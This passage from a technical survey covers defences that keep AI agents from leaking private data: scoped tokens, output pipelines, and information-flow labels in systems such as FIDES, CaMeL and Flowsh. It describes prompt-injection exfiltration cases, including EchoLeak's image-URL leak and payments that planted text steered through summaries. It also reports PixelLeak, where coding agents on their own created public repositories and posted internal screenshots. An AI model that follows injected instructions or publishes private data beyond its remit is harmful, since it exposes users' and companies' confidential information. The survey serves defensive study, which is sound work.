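A fresh policy for each request is therefore a sensible minimum. Within a request, the agent can start with narrow access and ask for one more permission when it gets stuck. CapScope can ask the user for approval outside the agent's conversation, so the model cannot approve the extra access itself. Bouras and colleagues switched this feature off in their tests, so they did not measure how often users would be asked or how well users would choose. The user may also have little more information than the agent about whether the extra access is necessary.

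### Tokens that are broader than tasks

Even when it is clear what an agent needs to do, a service may not offer a token limited to that. On GitHub, adding a label, posting a comment and editing an issue all require the same permission, write access to issues. A maintainer therefore cannot create a token that only lets an agent add labels.

Noyan found a similar problem with the invented company's permissions. One permission, to read the database, accounted for 34% of the weighted risk from unnecessary grants because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. Noyan concludes that a better model would not help much, and recommends splitting the permission by how sensitive the data is.

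Until services offer tokens with narrower permissions, developers can give the broad token to a separate program that passes on only the agent's permitted requests. GitHub's gateway works this way when it enforces a list of repositories, and so does Progent when it checks a tool's arguments. This only works if the agent can't bypass the program. Developers can easily leave a way around it, as in CapScope, where the search commands could read outside an agent's permitted folders.

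### Work that spans many repositories

Some agents are useful because they have broad access. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* suggests using workflows to assess code quality across hundreds of repositories, update shared dependencies and gather issues from many projects in one place, which an agent with access to a single repository cannot do.

However, few of these jobs require the same agent to have broad access and read strangers' posts. A company could give its public triage agent a token for the public repository only. When a report seems to involve private code, a maintainer could ask a second agent, which can read that code but replies only to staff. The person who filed the report would wait longer for an answer, but the first agent would have no private code to leak.

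The weak point is whatever passes between the agents. If the first agent forwards a summary of the stranger's report, the second may follow instructions in the summary and become the confused deputy that Ji and colleagues describe. Passing on a category from a fixed list would be safer than passing on free text, but it would give the second agent much less information. Either way, the second agent's replies have to stay private.

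### Permissions that pile up

An agent's access tends to grow because people add permissions when a missing one causes an error, but unnecessary permissions cause no trouble until an attacker uses them.

GitHub's token settings can give a workflow more access than it needs. According to the February 2026 guide, if a workflow does not specify a token for its GitHub tools, the system first looks for broader tokens stored in the repository and uses the default one only if it finds none. A team that stores a token for work across several repositories may therefore also give it to a triage workflow that doesn't need it. Workflow authors can prevent this by specifying a narrow token in each workflow.

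Temporary access is a more general remedy. An app token lasts for only one job, and CapScope starts every session with new lists, so neither carries old permissions into the next task. To review permissions that have to last, someone could adapt Aletheia's method by removing one, rerunning the agent's usual tasks and checking whether anything fails. A permission needed only once a year would look unnecessary in most such tests, so the reviewer would still have to judge the result.

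### Limits that disappear in a summary

A user can also set limits in words, for example by telling an agent which account to pay. A model may omit those words when it summarises a long session. Fei and colleagues studied the effect of this omission in November 2026.

Progent normally treats the latest user message as the user's request. But Claude Code and Codex insert their summaries as user messages, as they did with all 1,108 automatic summaries the researchers recorded. So when Progent writes a new policy after a summary, it may treat the summary as something the user wrote.

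In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. The agent reads a transaction that contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent permits it because it bases its next policy on the summary.

A policy based on a summary may not preserve even an explicit choice by the user. In another test, the user gave the agent their landlord's account number, and the agent later read a notice with a different number, planted by an attacker. The conversation was then summarised, and the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own messages never allowed it.

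Better summaries solve only part of the problem. The newer models that Fei and colleagues tested marked injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely marked false information that looked like an ordinary record.

Fei and colleagues prove that this difficulty applies to any system that sees only the text and not who wrote it. Let p be the probability that the system allows an action based on a genuine record, and q the probability that it allows the same action based on a forged one. Then

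p − q ≤ d,

where d measures how well anyone could distinguish the genuine texts from the forged ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forgeries look exactly like genuine records, d is 0, and the system cannot reject them more often without also rejecting more genuine records.

Their solution is to give the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still works from the summary. Software outside the model records each user message when it arrives, with a code that reveals any later change, and passes only those messages to the policy writer. If a message is missing or altered, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 sessions under attack, seven attacks succeeded when Progent used the summary and none when it used the recorded messages, as long as the agent was reading the summary.

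OpenAI has made a related change to Codex. Since 15 October 2026, a component that reviews the agent's actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words, not the user's.

Fei and colleagues tested their solution on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a product. The solution also protects only what the user has specified. If the user tells the agent to pay whatever account is in the landlord's notice, the recorded messages cannot show whether the notice is genuine. If an owner can express a limit as a token's scope, that limit does not depend on the conversation. A token that covers only the public repository still covers only that repository, however many times the conversation is summarised.

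## Output channels: limiting where an agent can send what it has read

Some agents need private data to do their work. Even an access token with only the permissions they need lets them read that data, so their owners also have to limit where the agents can send output.

### Kinds of output channel

Owners set up some channels on purpose, such as comments, emails and pull requests, and can usually read what the agent sent through them.

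Data can also leave as a side effect, as when an agent requests a web page whose address contains private data. If an agent's reply includes an image stored on another site, the reader's browser may request that image as soon as it displays the reply, sending any data contained in the image's address. A link does the same when somebody clicks on it, and some chat programs open links automatically to show a preview. These image and link requests come from the reader's side, so restricting the agent's own network connection does not stop them.

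An agent can also leave data where other people read it later, such as in a shared folder or a log. Logs are easy to overlook because people keep them for security. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, each run saves its prompts, outputs, code changes and logs in files, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, a working draft dated 1 October 2026, gives the example of an error message that carries private data into a public log.

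If another company runs the model, that company also receives everything in the prompt. An owner accepts this by choosing the provider, but any private code in the prompt still leaves the owner's systems.

### The confinement problem

Nobody can be sure that a list of channels is complete. The point goes back to Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer who lets someone else's program process private data but wants to be certain that the program cannot pass the data to its author.

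Lampson described several ways a program could leak a customer's data to the program's author. It could save the data in a file, send a message, or hide information in the customer's bill, which the author has to see. It could also vary how hard it worked, so that another program on the same machine could detect the changes in load. Lampson called a channel covert if nobody had intended it to carry information, such as these changes in load.

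A designer can close only the channels that somebody has thought of. Lampson wrote that forbidding a program from calling any other program would be sufficient, but he considered this impractical, and it would leave an agent with no tools.

GitHub excludes covert channels from its threat model. This is reasonable, since an attacker who can get a private file posted as a comment does not need a covert channel.

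### From a proposed comment to a published one

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to use unintended channels and will misuse the legitimate ones. The agent therefore never posts anything itself. A comment goes through these steps:

1. The agent runs with a read-only token. To comment, it calls a tool that records the proposed text in a buffer and posts nothing.
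2. The tool checks the form of the proposal. It accepts only the types of output that the workflow's author has allowed, and a comment may have at most 65,536 characters, 10 mentions of users and 50 links. If the text breaks a limit, the agent receives an error and can revise it.
3. When the agent has finished, a program searches the run's files for the workflow's secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, and masks them.
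4. A separate detection job gives the proposals to a model, which looks for signs of an attack. This job cannot write to GitHub.
5. If the proposals pass, another job checks their number and form again, removes dangerous markup and unapproved links, and confirms that the agent may write to the chosen repository.
6. That job, which holds the write permission, posts the comment.

The form checks run twice so that a proposal is still checked if it reaches the buffer some other way. An author can also require a person's approval before the write job runs.

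The limit on number mainly prevents floods, such as GitHub's example of a rogue agent that overwhelms maintainers with pointless issues. If the author allows three pull requests and the agent proposes four, the draft specification requires the job to reject all four.

The write job also restricts the destination. It can write only to the repository where the workflow runs, unless the author lists others by name. A comment goes to the thread that started the run unless the author has allowed the agent to choose another. These limits follow the rule that a principal, not a stranger's text, should determine who receives the result. On a public repository, however, anyone can read it.

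### The network firewall

The buffer covers only what the agent asks GitHub to post. An agent that can run programs may also try to connect to the internet directly, so GitHub places it behind a firewall. Web requests from the agent's container must go through a proxy, which forwards them only to domains on the workflow's allowlist.

A workflow's author can allow single domains or bundles of them, such as the sites that distribute Python packages. GitHub's compiler turns the author's file into a runnable workflow, and in strict mode it rejects wildcards that would allow a whole group of addresses. The firewall also logs each request, which helps investigators reconstruct what a misbehaving agent did.

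The firewall can block a request from the agent's container, but not one that a reader's browser makes a day later. The link filter can prevent that request by removing the address from the comment.

### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

Except for the detection step, these checks are deterministic, meaning a program applies a fixed rule and the same text always gets the same result. An attacker cannot persuade the program to make an exception, but the rule can test only what its author could state exactly.

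| Check | Who or what decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type, number and length | Fixed rule | Private text in an allowed comment |
| Known secrets | Fixed rule | Passwords that the workflow itself does not use |
| Links | Fixed rule | Private text in the comment, and links to approved sites |
| Destination | Fixed rule | Readers of a public thread who should not see the text |
| Firewall | Fixed rule | Data sent to approved sites, and anything the write job posts |
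| Detection step | Model | Whatever the model misjudges |

The program searches the run's files for the exact values of the secrets in the workflow's configuration. It should raise few false alarms, but it would miss a customer's password in a private document because that password is not in the configuration. The draft specification rates this masking as highly effective for known secrets. It rates searching for text that resembles a credential as only moderately effective, because new formats can evade the search.

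The detection step can consider meaning, which the fixed rules cannot. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a guide for workflow authors, the model checks the output for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets or malicious code changes. In the April 2026 version, any such finding blocked every proposed write. By November, GitHub described a policy that workflow authors configure, under which a finding leads to either a block or a review.

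If the detection job crashes, the workflow stops and no output gets through. A more serious weakness is that the job uses the same AI engine as the agent by default, so it may make the same mistakes. Workflow authors can add conventional scanners or use them instead of the model. The guide gives no figures for how many attacks or leaks the detection step catches.

### How a leak can pass every check

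Suppose a triage agent can read a private repository, and a stranger's issue leads it to quote a private design note in its proposed reply. The reply is a single comment, which the agent is allowed to post. It contains no password or link and goes to the thread that started the run, so no fixed rule would block it.

The detection model might stop it, but its instructions define a leaked secret as something like a key, a token or a password, and a design note is none of these. The model receives the workflow's prompt and the proposed output but cannot read the repositories, so it cannot check whether a paragraph came from a private file. The wording may not reveal the source either. For example, an explanation of how the program handles large files could come from the public manual or from an unreleased plan.

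The comment in GitLost went through this pipeline. The draft specification acknowledges that an agent may produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content within configured limits". It recommends monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review, all likely to find a leak only after publication. Secrecy labels would address the cause, because they record where the text came from.

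GitHub presents the product more confidently on its home page, where a diagram shows GitHub's safeguards cutting off all three parts of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and outbound access). The diagram counts only secrets and credentials as private data, and the sandbox does keep those from the agent by default. But Willison's warning covers anything private that the agent can read, including code. A triage workflow with a broad token, no integrity filter and permission to comment still meets all of his conditions, even though GitHub documents each of those settings.

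Choosing a narrower type of output can reduce the possible damage. A single choice from eight labels can carry at most three bits of information (2^3 = 8), while a comment can be long enough to hold an entire source file. A maintainer who needs only labels can therefore greatly limit what could leak by disallowing comments, although the choice of label could still reveal something small, such as whether a private file mentions a certain customer.

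### Workflows outside the protections

Direct write permissions and custom jobs, the exceptions that InfoQ reported at general availability, can both bypass these checks. An agent with a write token can post without using the buffer. A custom job, which is an extra step that the workflow's author adds, may send the agent's output anywhere the job's code and credentials allow. GitHub describes both as separate trust boundaries that do not inherit all of the safe-output protections.

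Workflow authors can also weaken the standard protections. One setting turns off the detection step, and others relax the sandbox and the firewall. A list of allowed outputs therefore does not show every place a workflow can send data. GitHub recommends inspecting the compiled workflow file, which contains the exact steps that will run.

The release also added protections. Citing other coverage of the launch, Rojas mentions enclaves, a form of isolation meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories, but does not explain how they work.

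### EchoLeak: a request that nobody chose to send

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is a documented case of data leaving as a side effect. Copilot answers questions by searching a user's emails and company documents, and an outsider could add text to that material by sending the user an email.

When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the search could bring up the outsider's email along with private documents. The email could cause Copilot to include an image in its answer, with private data in the image's address. The browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data out without the user clicking anything.

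Microsoft had several defences in place. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the page was supposed to load images only from approved addresses. The researchers found text that the classifier and the filter let through. The restriction on images failed because the approved addresses included a Microsoft service that could pass a request on to other sites.

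Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said no customers had been affected. Microsoft could make this fix because it controlled both Copilot and the page that displayed Copilot's answers.

### PixelLeak: a leak without an attacker

Output can also reach the wrong people when no one is attacking. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. Developers at over 300 organisations had published them, largely through coding agents doing ordinary work.

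Developers who had changed how their software looked asked agents to supply before-and-after screenshots for colleagues reviewing the change. A person could add an image to a pull request through GitHub's website, but agents usually work through a command-line tool, which at the time handled only text. Many agents put the images in a public repository so that the reviewers could see them, which also made them visible to everyone else.

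At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer had an agent check a repair to a billing page used inside the company. The agent set up a new public repository under the developer's own account and posted screenshots there that included a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents started posting publicly within a week and saved the practice as a skill, a set of instructions to reuse on later tasks. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features months from release.

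Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running Opus 5, on a private version of Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that GitHub could not display images from a private repository in a pull request's description. It also interpreted the task as forbidding extra files in the project, so it created a public repository for the screenshots. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether the reviewers could see the images but not who else could.

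One laboratory run cannot show how often agents make this choice, and Glow's total does not separate the images that agents published on their own initiative from the rest. At about a third of the organisations, developers were running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. Some agents found the tool by themselves, but some developers may have chosen it without realising that the images would be public.

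Companies had trouble noticing the leak. In 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub organisation. Scanners for leaked secrets helped little because they read text, not images.

The agents in Glow's account were following their own users' requests, so an integrity filter would have had no stranger's post to hide, and a classifier would have had no injected instruction to detect. Because the agents did not need to read any untrusted text, they would not have met the conditions of the lethal trifecta, and Meta's Rule of Two would have allowed them to run without supervision. Both rules are meant to address prompt injection, not leaks of this kind, but a company that relied on them alone would have had no protection against PixelLeak.

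Restricting the agents' actions could have worked whatever the cause. An agent without permission to create public repositories could not have created one, whether the idea came from a stranger or from its own reasoning. GitHub's pipeline applies this restriction by default by giving the agent a read-only token. In the manufacturer's case, however, the agent ran on the developer's laptop and could use the developer's personal account.

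GitHub has since closed the gap in its command-line tool, announcing on 1 September an option to attach images and videos to issues, pull requests and comments (GitHub, 2026). Four weeks later, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) still described image uploads as possible only in a browser. Agents with an older version of the tool, or with the workaround saved as a skill, may keep publishing screenshots.

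### The cost of closing a channel

Closing any channel takes away something useful. An agent that can only choose labels cannot ask a stranger which version of the program crashed. If a filter removes outside links, the agent cannot point that stranger to another project's manual. Without web access, a coding agent may be unable to install the packages a test needs. Keeping fewer logs reduces the amount of private data stored but makes an incident harder to investigate.

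Blocking a channel can also lead an agent to use a worse one. In PixelLeak, the agents had no private way to deliver the screenshots, but they had enough access to publish them. GitHub responded by adding a channel. A company that blocks a channel should therefore check what else the agent could use to finish the same task, and either provide a safe alternative or make sure the agent stops and reports the problem.

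Data can also leak through approved sites, because a list of allowed domains controls which sites an agent may contact but not who can read what arrives there. EchoLeak went through a Microsoft address, and the PixelLeak images stayed on GitHub, a site that a coding agent can hardly avoid.

Package registries raise the same problem. GitHub's ready-made bundle for JavaScript projects includes npm's website, because agents need packages from npm to build and test software. But anyone can open an npm account and publish there, and a list that allows a domain allows uploads to it as well as downloads. A company can avoid this by keeping its own read-only copy of the packages it uses and letting the agent reach only that copy. But someone has to maintain the copy, and the agent cannot try a package that nobody has added.

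## Information-flow control: tying what an agent may write to what it has read

A list of allowed sites or outputs permits the same actions whatever the agent has read. In GitLost, reading the private README and commenting on a public issue would each have been harmless alone. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of fetching a page from a public website, which is usually fine unless the agent has put private data into the address. An allowlist can prevent that leak only by leaving out the site, which also blocks ordinary browsing there.

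In information-flow control, software labels data, tracks the labels as the agent uses the data, and blocks any flow that the labels forbid. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* recommends the method because its checks are deterministic, whereas trained models and classifiers stop attacks only some of the time.

The idea is much older than language models. *SPA* (2026) traces it to two classic computer security models. Bell–LaPadula prevents sensitive data from flowing to anyone without permission to see it, and Biba prevents untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require more trustworthy data.

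### Labels and the reference monitor

GitHub Next describes the version of information-flow control that GitHub is building into Agentic Workflows. The agent and every piece of data each have two labels, and each label is a set of tags.

- The secrecy label records which private sources the data came from. A file from private repository A has the label {repo:A}, and a public issue has the empty label, {}.
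- The integrity label records how far the data can be trusted. A merged commit has more tags than a stranger's comment. GitHub derives these tags from the trust levels of its integrity filter.

A program called a guard assigns the tags, using GitHub-specific rules to determine, for example, whether a comment came from a collaborator. A second program, the reference monitor, checks each flow by comparing sets of tags and needs no information about what they mean. GitHub could therefore add Slack or a customer database by writing a new guard without changing the monitor, which keeps the monitor small enough to check thoroughly.

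When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result needs a label derived from both of theirs, called the join. For secrecy tags, the join is the union, so a text based on repositories A and B has the label {repo:A, repo:B}. For integrity tags, it is the intersection, because a text that mixes a maintainer's file with a stranger's comment should be trusted only as far as both sources are.

Kim and colleagues instead write the secrecy label as the set of people who may read the data. The join of two labels is then their intersection. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. The two notations have the same effect, since each new private source adds a tag in one and removes readers in the other.

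GitHub Next's rules for reading and writing are set relations. S is a secrecy label and I is an integrity label. The symbol ⊆ means that every tag on the left is also on the right, and ⊇ means that every tag on the right is also on the left.

| The agent's action | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read a resource | S(resource) ⊆ S(agent) | I(resource) ⊇ I(agent) |
| Write to a resource | S(agent) ⊆ S(resource) | I(resource) ⊆ I(agent) |

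In the read rule, I(agent) is the minimum level of trust that the workflow requires. GitHub already runs this rule as its integrity filter. The secrecy rule for writing is the one that could stop a leak, because it lets an agent write only to places whose label includes every private source in the agent's own label.

### A blocked leak and a blocked question

Suppose a triage agent has read a file in private repository A, so its secrecy label is {repo:A}. It then proposes a comment on a public issue. Anyone can read the comment, so its label is {}. The write rule requires {repo:A} ⊆ {}, which is false, so the monitor blocks the comment.

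Such a monitor would have blocked the comment in GitLost no matter how the researchers had worded their issue. It doesn't check the text of the comment, so an attacker can't get around it by having the agent translate or paraphrase the private file.

The same rule blocks harmless replies. The stranger may have forgotten to mention a version number, and after reading A the agent may only need to ask "Which version are you using?" That question reveals nothing, but the agent's label is still {repo:A} and the comment's is still {}. The agent's label reflects everything it has read, regardless of what a particular sentence contains. Letting the agent declare its own sentence harmless would return the decision to a model that an attacker may have fooled.

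The table applies the secrecy rule to agents that have read different things.

| What the agent has read | Its secrecy label | Public comment, {} | Comment inside A, {repo:A} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public issues only | {} | Allowed | Allowed |
| Private repository A | {repo:A} | Blocked | Allowed |
| Private repositories A and B | {repo:A, repo:B} | Blocked | Blocked |

An agent that has read two private repositories, A and B, cannot even comment in A, because some people who can read A may not have access to B.

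The order of the agent's steps also affects what it may write. If the agent asks for the version number before it opens A, the agent's label is still empty and the question goes through. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use the term "exposure planning" for deliberately choosing such an order. Exposure planning cannot help when the reply depends on the private file.

This example assumes that the agent's label grows as it reads. GitHub Next states a stricter read rule, which requires the agent's label to contain repo:A before the agent may open A. If a workflow's author sets that label at the start and it never changes, an agent with permission to read A can never comment publicly, even on days when it does not open A.

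### Whether GitHub enforces the secrecy rule

In June 2026, GitHub Next wrote that the system tracked secrecy but did not yet control it. On 12 July, GitHub added an opt-out for private-to-public flows, which suggests that default protections now enforce part of the rule.

One of those protections checks the visibility of a "sink", a place that receives data. Another seems to restrict some workflows to public repositories. According to GitHub, an author can switch off both protections, or exempt chosen tools from the visibility check alone. In strict mode, the compiler accepts the exemptions but doesn't allow an author to switch off both protections.

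The visibility check belongs to a policy that also covers safe outputs, so it should apply to public comments. The rest of that policy may do little in a workflow like the one in GitLost. GitHub derives that part from the list of repositories the agent may read, and if the workflow's author allows all repositories, it accepts every write. The visibility check would then be the only secrecy rule left. A code change shows that the check was built, but not how often it stops a leak.

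### Separating the planner from the reader

An agent's labels get worse because one model reads everything. In April 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes this dual-model pattern as a privileged model that can call tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads that data but cannot call tools.

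Suppose a maintainer asks for an email summarising the newest issue. The privileged model plans the work without seeing the issue:

1. Fetch the newest issue and store it as variable 1.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise variable 1, and store the summary as variable 2.
3. Email variable 2 to the maintainer.

Ordinary software carries out these steps and fills in the variables. An instruction hidden in the issue can reach only the quarantined model, which has no tools. In one of Kim and colleagues' attack runs, the attacker's text got no further than a quarantined model, and the command it contained could not run.

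The pattern protects the steps, but a hostile issue can still produce a false summary that the maintainer may believe. The privileged model also sometimes needs to know something about what the other model read, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that Willison's original version lets the privileged model see restricted outputs. If the output is a choice from a fixed list, such as "bug" or "question", the stranger can influence which prepared branch the plan takes but cannot add a new one.

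CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, derives the sequence of steps from the user's request and runs them in a custom interpreter, so untrusted data cannot change the sequence. The interpreter also tracks how each value may be used and applies the developer's policies before each tool call. For example, a policy might allow an email to contain data from repository A only if the recipient can read A.

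The policies are necessary because an attacker can cause a leak without changing the plan. If a user asks the agent to send a private file to the address given in a message that an attacker wrote, the agent follows the original plan and sends the file to the attacker. *Language-Based Agent Control* points out that CaMeL without policies still separates the models but does not check data flow.

Planning before reading suits requests that already specify the work, but not a request like "sort out the open issues", because the planner cannot determine in advance which steps the issues will require. The most vulnerable requests in AutoDojo likewise left the choice of action to outside text. A planner can include steps for some possibilities, such as opening any log attached to an issue, but only for those someone has anticipated.

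*Language-Based Agent Control* offers a compromise in which the model that reads untrusted text may call tools, but its labels limit which calls it can make afterwards.

### FIDES: labels on the agent's context

FIDES, a design from Microsoft researchers, keeps a secrecy label and an integrity label for the planner's context, which is everything the planning model has seen so far. According to *SPA*, the context label combines the labels of all that information, and FIDES checks each tool call against the context label and the labels of the values in the call.

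Kim and colleagues give the two basic policies for such a system:

- An integrity policy allows an action only if the decision to take it, and every relevant value in it, depends on trusted sources alone.
- A secrecy policy allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it.

A developer can apply the integrity policy to consequential actions, such as changing a file that runs automatically, and leave harmless ones unrestricted.

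With these policies alone, the planner would lose its trusted status as soon as it read a stranger's comment. FIDES therefore also uses the dual-model pattern to keep untrusted text out of the planner's context for as long as possible.

According to Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's comparison of such systems, FIDES guarantees both noninterference for integrity and explicit secrecy. Noninterference means that replacing the untrusted text with any other text would not change the protected actions. A developer can check for this informally by imagining a different text in place of the stranger's. Explicit secrecy covers data that the system passes on directly, but not hints in the agent's behaviour, such as answering an issue only when a private file mentions the same fault.

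### Conflux: the authority of everyone involved

Conflux, published in November 2026, does not sort sources into trusted and untrusted. Its rule, under which both Ava and Ben needed permission to update the record, has a simple general form. If X is the set of principals who influenced an action and P(u) is the set of actions that principal u may take, then

allowed actions = the intersection of P(u) over all u in X.

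Each additional principal can remove actions from this set but never add any. Conflux takes the permissions from the organisation's existing access-control system, so nobody has to write separate labels or policies for the agent.

That guarantee would not have stopped GitLost. The stranger and the workflow's owner both had permission to comment on the public issue, so a comment containing the private README would have passed the authority check. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt state that their theorem does not cover leaks or messages. Conflux separately checks who may read data and who may see the result. Those checks might have blocked the comment, but the proof does not cover them.

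The measurements of Conflux's rule are also limited. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested it on 351 symbolic cases of delegation, with no language model. In 208 of them, the task could be completed safely, and in 48, a careless rule would allow a violation. They compared three ways of deciding who had influenced an action:

| Who counts as an influence | Safe tasks allowed | Violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
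| Only the person who made the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| The authenticated authors of the data | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The last row shows how the rule performs with a perfect record of authorship. A company with an incomplete record would have to assume more possible authors, and doing so blocked about one safe task in six in this test. The researchers also ran AgentDojo tasks, but only ones that read data, so those runs don't measure how well Conflux controls an agent's actions or how much useful work it prevents.

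### Flowsh: labels for commands

Labels are easiest to apply to a tool with one clear purpose, such as sending an email. Coding agents also use a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and a single command can start other programs that open hundreds of files and contact several websites. Nobody can reliably predict those effects from the command's text. Kim and colleagues built Flowsh to observe them while the command runs:

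1. Flowsh starts the command in a sandbox and gives it the label of the agent's context.
2. A monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, and a proxy records every site it contacts. Flowsh joins their labels to the command's label.
3. Before the proxy forwards a network request, it checks whether the destination may receive data with the current label. If not, the request stays unsent.
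4. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh applies them if the policy allows it, and otherwise asks for approval.
5. Flowsh stores the label with each changed file, so that a later session inherits the restrictions.

In symbols, with ⊔ for the join,

command's label = context ⊔ values passed in ⊔ files opened ⊔ sites contacted.

Flowsh treats every network request as a write, even a request to view a page, because the address can carry data. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki.

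The researchers tested Flowsh on 17 office and software tasks, including triaging GitHub issues, and on 19 attacks. They used GPT-6.2 Sol and ran each test three times. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chose everything a model wrote once the attacker's text had reached that model. The model's own resistance therefore could not lower the attack success rate. The table gives the results when nobody was available to approve exceptions.

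| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox, with fixed lists of files and sites | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox, with almost no network access | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% |

Flowsh stopped every attack and completed more tasks than the other defences that did so. The standard sandbox completed still more tasks and let through only 3 of 39 attacks. Whether Flowsh's extra protection is worth completing fewer tasks depends on how much harm one successful attack would do.

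The version that labels only the context resembles FIDES but is not a fair test of it. This version cannot track what a command has read, so it treats all shell output as both untrusted and private. The 23.5-point difference between it and Flowsh shows how much monitoring the command helps.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks without attacks, agents completed 61.8% with Flowsh, 77.9% with the lax sandbox, and 21.3% when only the context was labelled. Across the various tests, completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh than with the lax sandbox and used 17% to 55% more tokens.

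### Label creep

Label creep is the tendency of labels to become more restrictive as work goes on. It happens because each join can add a restriction and nothing in the basic rules removes one. An agent that starts with an empty label may be unable to post anything publicly a few hours later.

Ordinary software has this problem too, but a programmer can often see which inputs affect which results. If a program adds two public numbers and separately reads a private one, the sum can stay public. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet trace inputs to results this way inside a language model, so a system has to assume that the output carries the labels of every input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that developers must choose which parts of the input to label separately, although the model processes them as one stream.

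Flowsh is similarly cautious. It applies the private label even if a command opens a private file without reading it. It also applies the label to files the command wrote before opening the private one, because it checks file changes only at the end and does not record the order.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent label creep. They generated 1,000 task graphs, each with 20 tool calls and random dependencies between them, and distributed the calls among five agents. Some calls introduced a sensitive label. An agent that received the label kept it for the rest of the task and passed it on with anything it sent.

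The simulation compared nine fixed network layouts with an ideal baseline, in which two agents are directly linked if and only if one needs the other's results. Utility loss was measured as the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. This is only a proxy for lost work, because no language model ran in the simulation and a call counted as a loss might still be allowed in practice.

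Denser networks, with more direct links between agents, lost less utility. The rank correlation between density and utility loss reached −0.96 across the nine layouts. In a sparse network, messages pass through agents that do not need them, and those agents pick up the label. In the star layout, every message goes through one central agent. With four sensitive calls per task, the extra loss compared with the ideal baseline was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for a hierarchy and 3 for a ring. A full mesh, with a link between every pair of agents, matched the baseline.

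The simulation's design nearly guarantees the correlation, because messages take the shortest path and every agent on the path keeps the label. The same pattern would be more surprising in a real group of agents, but Gregory and colleagues leave that test to later work.

Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each one has its own context. But a mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links to monitor, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents also helped. Even the ideal baseline had losses that no rearrangement could remove, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to relax labels.

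Keeping data out of the context can avoid some of the creep. RTBAS, a system that Kim and colleagues describe, predicts which inputs the agent's next output will need and removes inputs with more restrictive labels. A wrong prediction may spoil the answer, but it should not cause a leak, because the model cannot reveal text it no longer has. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input. These would block less work, but an estimate gives a weaker guarantee than a worst-case rule.

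### Declassification

Companies sometimes want to release private data. The code for a new feature may become public on release day, and a support agent may need a customer's private records to answer that customer. Declassification is a deliberate decision to release labelled data to someone the label would otherwise exclude.

A person or a model can make that decision. People make mistakes when they have to approve many requests. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call receives the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if it is unrelated in meaning to all of the records. This check would probably let the agent ask "Which version are you using?" But the check is another classifier, and an attacker who influences the proposed output can try to word it so that the classifier labels it unrelated.

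A maintainer could instead approve that exact question in advance. The agent would then choose only whether to post it, and that single choice reveals at most one bit of information about what the agent has read.

Robust declassification, a more general rule from a 2001 paper by Zdancewic and Myers, allows private data to be released only if an attacker could not have influenced the decision to release it. In Flowsh, a network request may go ahead if either everything that influenced it is trusted or the destination is allowed to read the data.

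Suppose a maintainer tells an agent to write public release notes from a private list of changes written entirely by maintainers. The agent may publish the notes, because no outsider's text could have caused the disclosure. The agent may not publish them if somebody has pasted a customer's error message into the list and the system has correctly labelled it as untrusted.

The table shows how the rule treats a public destination. It also gives Flowsh's results on the 17 tasks, grouped by the data each task required.

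| Data the task required | May the agent send it anywhere? | Runs completed with nobody to approve exceptions | Runs completed with a perfect approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | Yes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and private | Yes, by robust declassification | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
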